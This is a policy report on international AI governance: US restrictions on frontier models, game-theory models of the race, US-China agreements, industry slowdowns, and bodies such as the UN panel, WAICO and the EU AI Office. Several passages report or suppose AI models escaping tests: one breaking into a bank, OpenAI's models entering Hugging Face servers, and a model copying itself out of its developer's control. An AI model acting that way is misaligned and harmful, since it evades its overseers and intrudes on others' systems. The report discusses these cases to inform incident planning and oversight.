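| | Large gap | Small gap |
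|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| **Slow progress** | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group has systems that nobody else can easily copy, and the United States has the means and the motive to ration them. Winter-Levy sees the beginnings of this scenario in the June restrictions. When other models are nearly as good as the best one, rationing achieves much less, because a country that loses access can switch. Its bigger problem is then putting AI to good use before its competitors do.

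The present doesn't match a single scenario. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, but AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which came out in June and September, show that a few months can make a large difference in hacking. A country that wants to protect its power grid may therefore already be in something like Chokepoint World, while the gap hardly matters to one that wants to summarise hospital records.

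The most obvious way to avoid dependence is to build a national model. A government that owns the weights doesn't need anyone's permission to run them, and it can train the model on its own language and laws. Matching the frontier is harder, because the United States and China have most of the world's data-centre capacity. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match them alone, though middle powers can keep a meaningful choice if they act together.

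*Locked in*, published in November by the British think tank IPPR, reaches a similar conclusion for Britain. It expects the country to keep depending on American frontier models and recommends managing that dependence with other middle powers that bring real capabilities of their own. Pooling money, researchers and computing power would make a strong model more affordable, but the problem of access would arise again among the partners. If the shared model runs in one country's data centre, that country could cut off the others. Each partner would therefore need its own copy of the weights, which would give thieves more targets.

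Allies could also bargain with something the United States needs. Winter-Levy argues that control of a chokepoint in the AI supply chain is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable when AI most threatens a country's position. The best-known example is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips use. Other countries might offer cheap electricity for data centres, or data such as national health records.

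A threat to withhold chipmaking machines, electricity or data is only useful if Washington believes it. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from supplying machines, it would hurt a major Dutch company and chipmakers in friendly countries, and it might provoke retaliation in trade or defence. American pressure has already led the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales to China, so having a critical supplier doesn't guarantee a country control over what that supplier sells. Electricity and data provide less leverage because developers can usually find another seller.

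Chokepoints also take a long time to build. Winter-Levy cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a successful bet, but a country that starts now may not have four decades. IPPR thinks Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint on its own, even with ambitious reform. Bargaining therefore seems best suited to the few countries that already have something scarce, and to other countries acting together. It would probably work better as a quiet reason for Washington to avoid a cutoff than as an open threat during one.

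Keeping an open-weight model as a backup is the cheapest form of insurance against a shutdown. Suppose a European firm gains €100,000 a month from Fable and could gain €70,000 from an open model, which costs €2,000 a month to keep ready. An 18-day shutdown would cost the firm about €60,000 without the backup and €18,000 with it. The €42,000 saved would cover 21 months of upkeep, so the backup would be worth keeping if the firm expected a shutdown that long at least once every 21 months. These numbers are invented, but many firms could make the same calculation.

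Open models are better insurance for routine office work than for cyber defence, where the attacker may have a stronger model. The best open models are also Chinese, and China's proposed export controls could stop the next version from being released abroad. A sensible government would probably use American models while they are available, keep open ones ready, and invest with its neighbours in whatever they do best.

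### Safety restriction or political leverage?

Governments will sometimes have good reasons to restrict a model, and allies can't expect them to give up that power. But a government can describe almost any restriction as a safety measure. Four tests can help to tell the difference:

1. **Stated evidence.** The government explains what danger it has found, at least in confidence to someone independent who can check it.
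2. **A narrow target.** The restriction covers the people, models and uses that create the danger, and applies equally to other developers' models with the same problem.
3. **A time limit.** It expires on a set date unless the government justifies an extension.
4. **Review.** Somebody outside the department that issued the order can change or end it, using criteria known in advance.

The government presented its evidence for the June order poorly. Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason, and Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence. The need to keep some details from attackers doesn't explain why the government couldn't show them in writing to the company that had to fix the problem.

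The order was far too broad. It restricted people by nationality, although a way around a model's safeguards works equally well for American and foreign criminals. It covered allied governments as well as hostile ones, but it didn't restrict other models that, according to Anthropic's tests, could do the same things. A narrower order could have suspended Fable's answers to security questions for everyone until Anthropic had repaired the safeguards, while biologists, lawyers and teachers kept using the model for other work.

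Lutnick's order had no time limit either. He imposed the requirement "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It ended after 18 days because the two sides reached an agreement.

The record on review is slightly better. CAISI tested the new safeguards before the department lifted the controls, although CAISI is part of the same department. A congressional committee questioned Kessler, but only after the controls had ended. The four House members had to ask what criteria the department would use to restore access and who would decide.

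An order that fails these tests was badly made, but its purpose was not necessarily political. An inexperienced department acting in a hurry could have made every one of these mistakes in good faith. One way to identify leverage is to look at what the government received before it relented. Repaired safeguards directly address the concern behind the order, and earlier access for testers is closely related to it. Computing power for the government's own research is harder to connect to the danger. Neither of Lutnick's letters, as reported, demanded anything from foreign governments, so there is stronger evidence of leverage over Anthropic than over allies.

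The White House's request about AISI is different. It would naturally end once American tests were complete, but the stated reasons for it were the developers' nationality and the security of American systems, not any fault in how the British handle models. Britain would have more reason to suspect it was being pressured if Washington ever tied the timing of AISI's access to an unrelated dispute, such as one over trade or Britain's rules for online speech.

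Congress could give the government emergency powers that pass all four tests. The law might let the Commerce Department suspend a model for 14 days on its own authority, but require an independent panel with access to secret evidence to approve any extension. The order of 12 June would then have expired on 26 June, the day Lutnick began to relax it, unless he had persuaded the panel to extend it. Rasser also wants the United States and its allies to recognise one another's security reviews. American officials would then accept AISI's findings and have a reason to want the British to test new models early.

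## What global cooperation means and when rivals would choose it

Rasser suggests that the United States and its allies recognise one another's security reviews. It is less clear why rivals would cooperate, whether they are the American and Chinese governments or companies competing for the same customers. A rival may accept a form of cooperation that demands little of it, such as exchanging reports of accidents, and still refuse to give up any of its lead.

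### From incident reports to joint development

Cooperation can take six main forms. Each usually requires the parties to reveal more of their secrets or accept more restrictions on their choices than the one above it in the table.

| Step | What the parties have to do | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Agree on what counts as an incident, whom to tell and how fast | Some embarrassment, and hints about what their systems can do |
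| Common tests | Run the same tests in the same conditions and exchange the results | Secrecy about their models' strengths |
| Common standards | Require the same safeguards at the same level of capability | The freedom to decide how safe is safe enough |
| Mutual checks | Let the other side, or an inspector both trust, examine their work | Secrecy about their methods and computing power |
| Agreed limits | Stop at a set level of capability or computing power | Possibly their lead |
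| Joint development | Pool researchers, computers and weights | Sole control of the technology |

Suppose a Chinese company's model escapes during a test and breaks into an American bank. If the two governments share incident reports, an official in Beijing can warn Washington that it was an accident, and the Americans are less likely to treat it as an attack. Sharing reports requires little trust because both sides gain from the warning. Agreeing to a limit on AI development requires much more, because if one side secretly ignores the limit, the other may find out only after it has fallen behind.

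Allies have already gone beyond incident reports. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used common tests to assess Kimi K3 together in July. The order isn't strict, though, since two states could ban one dangerous use of AI without ever testing a model together.

Agreement on wording doesn't count as cooperation here, because a government can keep such an agreement without changing anything it does. One test of a more substantial agreement is whether anyone could catch a party breaking it. A promise to report an incident within 24 hours passes this test, but a promise to keep AI under human control is too vague to pass until someone defines control.

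### When holding back pays

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can help explain when rivals would hold back. In a simple example, two sides, A and B, each either hold back for the sake of safety or race ahead. The numbers below are invented scores for how well each side does, with A's score first. In this version, a side scores highest when it races and the other holds back.

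| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 1, although both would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

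Now suppose a side that races alone still wins, but its unsafe system harms both sides, so the winner gets 2 instead of 4.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best choice now depends on what it expects from B. If p is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 3p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so holding back is better when p is more than one half. Two sides that trust each other will both hold back and have no reason to cheat, but two sides that don't will race, even though both would be better off if both held back. Reassurance is therefore valuable in this game, which is known as a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it were sure that B would hold back, because racing would let it win.

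Which game a side sees depends on how dangerous it thinks winning with unsafe AI would be for the winner. People who think the dangers are a hoax see a prisoner's dilemma, while people who fear losing control of AI see a stag hunt. Fear on one side isn't enough for cooperation, because if B sees a stag hunt but believes that A sees a prisoner's dilemma, B expects A to race and has to race too.

A penalty for cheating can make holding back worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the sides agree to hold back, the chance of catching a cheat is d, and a cheat who is caught loses F. Racing alone is then worth 4 − d × F on average, while holding back is worth 3. The agreement holds once d × F is at least 1. The sides need to catch a cheat half the time if the penalty is 2, but only one time in five if it is 5.

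No court can fine the United States or China for building a model, so the most natural penalty is for the other side to start racing again. That lowers the cheater's payoff from 3 to 1 in the next round. If cooperation then resumes, the sides need to catch half of all cheating to deter it. But the threat works only if there is a next round. A side that expects to win outright by cheating once has little to fear from retaliation, so agreements are easier to make while nobody is close to a decisive lead.

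### A model of the race to build AI first

In practice, developers don't simply choose between racing and holding back but decide how many precautions to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of that decision:

- Each of n teams has a random level of capability, c, between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
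- The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds.

The letter e stands for enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or complete safety if that number is 1 or more. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises.

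The table uses the researchers' formulas with µ set to 1. At this value, dropping every precaution gives a team the same speed advantage that the most capable possible team has over the least capable.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
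| 5 teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk of disaster, whether there are two teams or five and whatever they know about one another. To reduce enmity, the researchers suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. Risk also falls when skill matters more than risk-taking. If µ, which measures the relative importance of skill, is 2, the chance of disaster for two fully hostile teams falls to between 0 and 42%, depending on what they know.

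Surprisingly, information about capabilities makes the race in the model more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut precautions, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. This is a problem for common tests, which show rivals how good each other's AI systems are, but less so for incident reports, which mostly reveal what went wrong. The race model can't measure the benefit of such reports, because its teams already know how safe each level of precaution is. Armstrong and his colleagues also recognise that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

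Some of the model's assumptions fit 2026 badly. It assumes a single winner whose AI settles everything, but several developers now release similar AI systems within months of one another. It also assumes that precautions slow a company down, which isn't always true, because customers don't want an AI system that deceives them. A single winner would become more realistic if AI systems drove the development of successively more capable AI systems, known as recursive self-improvement, because a small lead could then grow quickly.

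### What the United States and China agreed

When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, their delegations were mismatched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Before the 2026 talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to begin with basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

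When Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Such a channel could deliver the warning in the bank example. But the White House did not define "incident", and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Until the governments settle this, neither would break the agreement by failing to report an incident.

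The two governments described even the terminology differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" and named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's list of the same outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and to "AI incidents". The name hardly matters, but governments that publish different accounts of what they agreed to call the technology may also differ about what counts as an incident.

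President Trump soon ruled out going much further. On 26 September he told reporters that he "would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", as Al Jazeera reported in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This position is compatible with a channel for incidents but not with common standards or agreed limits.

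China's government didn't want a slowdown either. Ten days before the summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate about AI's dangers "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Many in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead. Asia Times had reported in July that Chinese commentators took Washington's interest in talks as a sign that it feared losing the race.

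The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account emphasised keeping AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

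Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence, he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", a much narrower promise. The agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

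A rule about military decisions may still be a sensible place to start, because it looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. Neither country gains much from an AI system that starts a war by mistake, so each has a reason to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Bessent made a similar point when he said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. But compliance would be very hard to check. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine would still count as "involved", and a foreign government couldn't easily find out how long the officer had.

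Competition and safety are much harder to separate when an agreement limits the technology itself. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Beijing may see the restrictions as evidence that Washington intends to race. Brookings lists chip controls, open models and China's access to American models among the issues a dialogue must address.

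### Can companies agree to slow down?

Developers face a similar problem among themselves. In mid-September Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called on the industry to slow down, and Trump rejected the idea two days later, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that month, 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

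American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to delay new models comes close to that. The law exists because companies that stop competing can charge more for worse products. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman said in September that AI companies would need exemptions to talk about slowing down together (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*), but he has also said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Altman's two positions are compatible, because a company can tell its rivals how to detect a deceptive model without agreeing when anyone will release one.

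On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press (2026) reported the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. If the public statements are the only evidence, the case looks weak, because several executives can independently favour the same policy and American courts generally protect companies that lobby the government together. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives out of meetings where they might reach a real agreement.

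In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for incident reports, common tests and shared safety research. It is less suitable for agreed limits, because a regulator's promise not to sue doesn't stop customers from suing. A waiver written into law could prevent those suits, but it would have to cover only specific agreements and expire on a set date, or companies might use it to avoid competing on price.

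Congress could also set the limit itself. Companies would then need no agreement with one another and no waiver, because they would be obeying a law. The law would also penalize companies that exceeded the limit, whereas a company that broke an illegal agreement to slow down would risk little except its reputation, because no court would enforce the agreement.

The White House Accord gives some idea of what reputation alone can do. Altman said that in some sense it "has no real power", but he expected social pressure to give it some force between the companies. Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber and colleagues, and said he would name someone to oversee the accord. A committee could make broken promises easier to notice, which would raise d in the formula for the prisoner's dilemma, but d × F stays small if F is only bad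 publicity.

### Agreeing on what to do when prevention fails

Rivals that won't limit development could still plan together for accidents. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and hardly cover how companies, governments and the operators of power grids or hospitals would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha compares the frameworks with how other fields prepare for disasters but doesn't analyse a dataset or test the proposals.

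The gap persists because of incentives. A company that pays for emergency planning bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. It also loses room to negotiate once it has written down exactly what would make it act. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people who preferred to cooperate still stopped investing enough to avoid a catastrophe when they didn't know where the danger point was. AI developers are similarly unsure how capable a model has to be before it becomes dangerous, and how their rivals would react to a dangerous model.

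Three other fields suggest what a solution might include. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. The International Health Regulations require states to report certain outbreaks within a set time. In the United States, designated agencies maintain permanent lines of communication with critical infrastructure operators. These systems developed over decades, often after disasters, and there may be less time to build them for AI. AI incidents are also harder to classify. Mengesha's example is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself.

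The main proposal is a Scenario Response Registry, which would work in four stages:

1. An independent panel with changing membership writes a set of scenarios.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
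4. The participants practise the plans in exercises and revise them after real incidents.

A model might break out of a test and enter another company's servers, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July. The developer might plan to shut the model down at once, while the victim might plan to keep it running and trace what it had touched. Each plan is reasonable alone, but shutting the model down would destroy evidence the victim needs. An exercise would let the companies discover this conflict before a real break-in, when it would do much less harm.

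Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. Companies could also post bonds and lose them if they failed to act when their own conditions were met. In a stag hunt, this would help because each side would learn from the plans what to expect from the other, and the bonds would make the plans more believable. A filed plan needn't reveal how capable a company's models are, so it should avoid most of the danger that Armstrong and his colleagues found in shared information.

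The weakest point is enforcement, because companies could file impressive plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out, and a registry full of such plans might give officials false confidence. Mengesha accepts this but argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, especially if people need practice. This is convincing for a small voluntary registry, which needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. Linking regulation to the quality of the plans is riskier, because companies would have a reason to write plans that please whoever grades them. Mengesha considers a global agreement unrealistic for now and would start within countries or between allies, using compatible procedures that others could adopt later.

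### The case against cooperating

Opponents worry first that the other side will cheat. A government can't easily see what a rival is training inside a data centre, and a company can hide a model it uses only internally. This is a serious objection to agreed limits. It is a weak objection to an incident channel, because if China failed to report an accident, the United States would be no worse off than without the channel. Better verification would make more ambitious agreements possible, and the prisoner's dilemma shows that it wouldn't have to catch every violation.

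The leader may also lose its advantage, which is Trump's main concern. Trump says people who want to slow AI down want to stop American progress, while many in China suspect a slowdown would protect the American lead. Either could be right, depending on the terms. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If both countries pause for three months, it is still six months ahead afterward. If both agree to stop at the same level of capability, China reaches that level six months after the United States does, and the lead disappears. Negotiators could combine the two, such as by following a short pause with a capability limit that rises over time, but neither side will accept a deal until it knows which kind it is.

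A large lead is also a reason to be more careful. In the race model, when all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, because it can do so and still win. If the United States is leading by a lot, it could give up some of that lead to improve safety without China's agreement. Leaders who believe a rival is close behind have a better excuse for hurrying, but they also have more to gain from a deal.

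Cooperation among companies risks becoming a cartel. Developers that agree to delay their models could also save money on research and keep prices high, while justifying the delay on safety grounds. Governments can reduce this risk by attending the meetings, publishing the agreements and forbidding any discussion of prices or customers. Even so, an agreement that delays every new model by a year would deserve more suspicion than one that delays only models that fail a specific test.

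The companies with the most expertise would probably write many of the rules. A safety audit that costs $5 million is a small expense for a company worth $2 trillion but could ruin a start-up, so incumbents might support a strict standard partly because it keeps competitors out. Legislators can address this by applying the costly duties only to models above a high threshold of capability, and by letting small developers, independent researchers and customers help draft the rules. Countries face the same problem. If the United States and China set the limits by themselves, the rules could keep India or Brazil in their current position before either had a chance to compete.

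## The international bodies that exist today

India and Brazil already have seats in several bodies that discuss AI, including the United Nations and the G20 group of large economies. Few of those bodies can compel developers to act. The clearest example of a body that can is the European Union's AI Office, where neither country has a vote.

### The network of government testers

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), along with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not a member. Governments founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They dropped the word "safety" after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to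 share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes are mostly learning to measure the same thing in the same way. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on public tests of arithmetic, reading and general knowledge. The network reported that the teams recorded each setting they chose, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, so that they could discuss how those choices affected the results.

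Two later exercises came closer to testing for real dangers. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a test of AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The United States is not listed as a participant in either test.

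In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping proper logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is useful because results from different tests, such as AISI's and Epoch AI's estimates of the cyber gap, are hard to compare.

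The network has no power over developers, though. Britain coordinates it, and Anthropic still released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access first.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance with one resolution. According to Fudan University, the panel gathers scattered research into a common set of facts, and the dialogue gives governments a place to discuss them.

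The panel has 40 experts from every region, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The United States voted against the experts' appointment in February 2026. In July the panel published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings. The panel has no right to inspect companies or demand their data, so it relies mostly on what others disclose.

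The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) has scheduled the next for New York in May 2027. Ten months is a long gap in a field where Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in five months. The Dialogue also can't adopt binding rules, but it is one of the few places where governments without an AI industry can question governments that have one.

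### The G7, the OECD and the AI summits

The G7 governments wrote the Hiroshima code in 2023 but have no staff to check who follows it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, does some of this work. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer its standard questionnaire on how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. Readers can compare how companies say they test their models, but the OECD doesn't audit the answers, and developers that don't take part face no penalty.

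At a private lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set rules for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Anthropic's Amodei wanted it to cover access to frontier models and trade in chips, and to exclude China, while OpenAI's Altman proposed an international forum. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could play a leading role. The timing was awkward because the American order against Fable and Mythos had cut off most of the governments present five days earlier. The coalition remains the executives' proposal, and the G7 did not add an enforcement body at the summit.

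The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 include more countries. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 is voluntary and mostly concerns spreading AI's benefits. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed it, including the United States and China. Each host sets its own agenda, and the series has no permanent office, so nobody is responsible for checking whether participants kept the promises they made at the previous summit. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

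### China's new organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. They signed it in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. The signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, and the members come mainly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The United States has not joined.

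WAICO's future role is still unclear. Xinhua reports that the agreement commits members to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no power to test models or inspect developers. After the signing, members still had to settle the organisation's leadership and governance.

The most concrete offer from the Shanghai conference where WAICO debuted was 5,000 training places for developing countries, described in CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). Shared equally among the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, the places would train about 37 people per country. They could staff a small testing institute in each, if they went home and their governments hired them. WAICO might also bring Chinese developers into joint tests, which NAAIMES can't easily do. Those developers make the strongest models that anyone can download, so even a modest testing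 programme in Shanghai would be valuable.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act applies to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and foreign developers must normally appoint a representative in the EU. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, fine the developer and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. The Act still applies to Meta, which refused to sign the EU's voluntary code.

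The EU is the only international body described here with legal power over American and Chinese developers, but that power depends on the European market. In the spring the Commission had to request access to Mythos Preview like everyone else. The EU also has little power over a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research, even though such a model could speed up the company's work or escape from a test.

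Other countries may benefit from the EU's rules without having any say in them. If OpenAI builds better monitoring to comply with them, it will probably use the same monitoring for customers in Kenya. But OpenAI doesn't have to, and the EU's AI Office has no duty to act for Kenyans.

### Three declarations in November

On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, and France did not sign (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron hosted his own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

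Governments have published different lists of the declaration's signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra governments but not the missing company. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not.

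OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed Macron's Paris Call. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The French safety group CeSIA criticised the call.

Its complaint is mostly fair. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company could comply without changing anything. The signatories promise only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Two promises are firmer. Developers must be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories will also publish the non-sensitive results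 of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them, whose existence anyone can check in a year.

On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that the companies must also be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

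This is only a request, because a secretary-general can't require states to negotiate. The United States and China can also each veto a binding Security Council resolution. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press states to meet the deadline he set.

Britain's proposal, the Manchester Compact, dates from 30 November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on it in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

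- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI will publish standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The details of those standards will matter more than the guardrails, which are too general for anyone to violate.

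The G20 is a sensible place to try, because it includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and the African Union. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs support from Washington and Beijing, and Trump had rejected global rules for AI less than two weeks before Burnham spoke. Britain is also putting international agreement ahead of its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the compact fails, Britain will have gone a year with neither an agreement nor a domestic law, which could have served as a model for other countries.

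### Standards written by companies

Companies are also writing standards. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn broad international standards into criteria that an assessor can check, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Under Appia's approach, if a firm built a hospital booking system on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would supply evidence about the model once, and the firm would have to test only what it added.

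The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects and gets much of its money from corporate members, hosts Appia. Appia's members back it, and all 13 initial members are companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard, Siemens and the Norwegian testing firm Nemko, according to Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Launches Appia Foundation To Standardize Assessment Frameworks*. In effect, companies fund and control Appia, and some of them will be assessed under its criteria or paid to carry out assessments. None of the 13 has its headquarters in China or a developing country.

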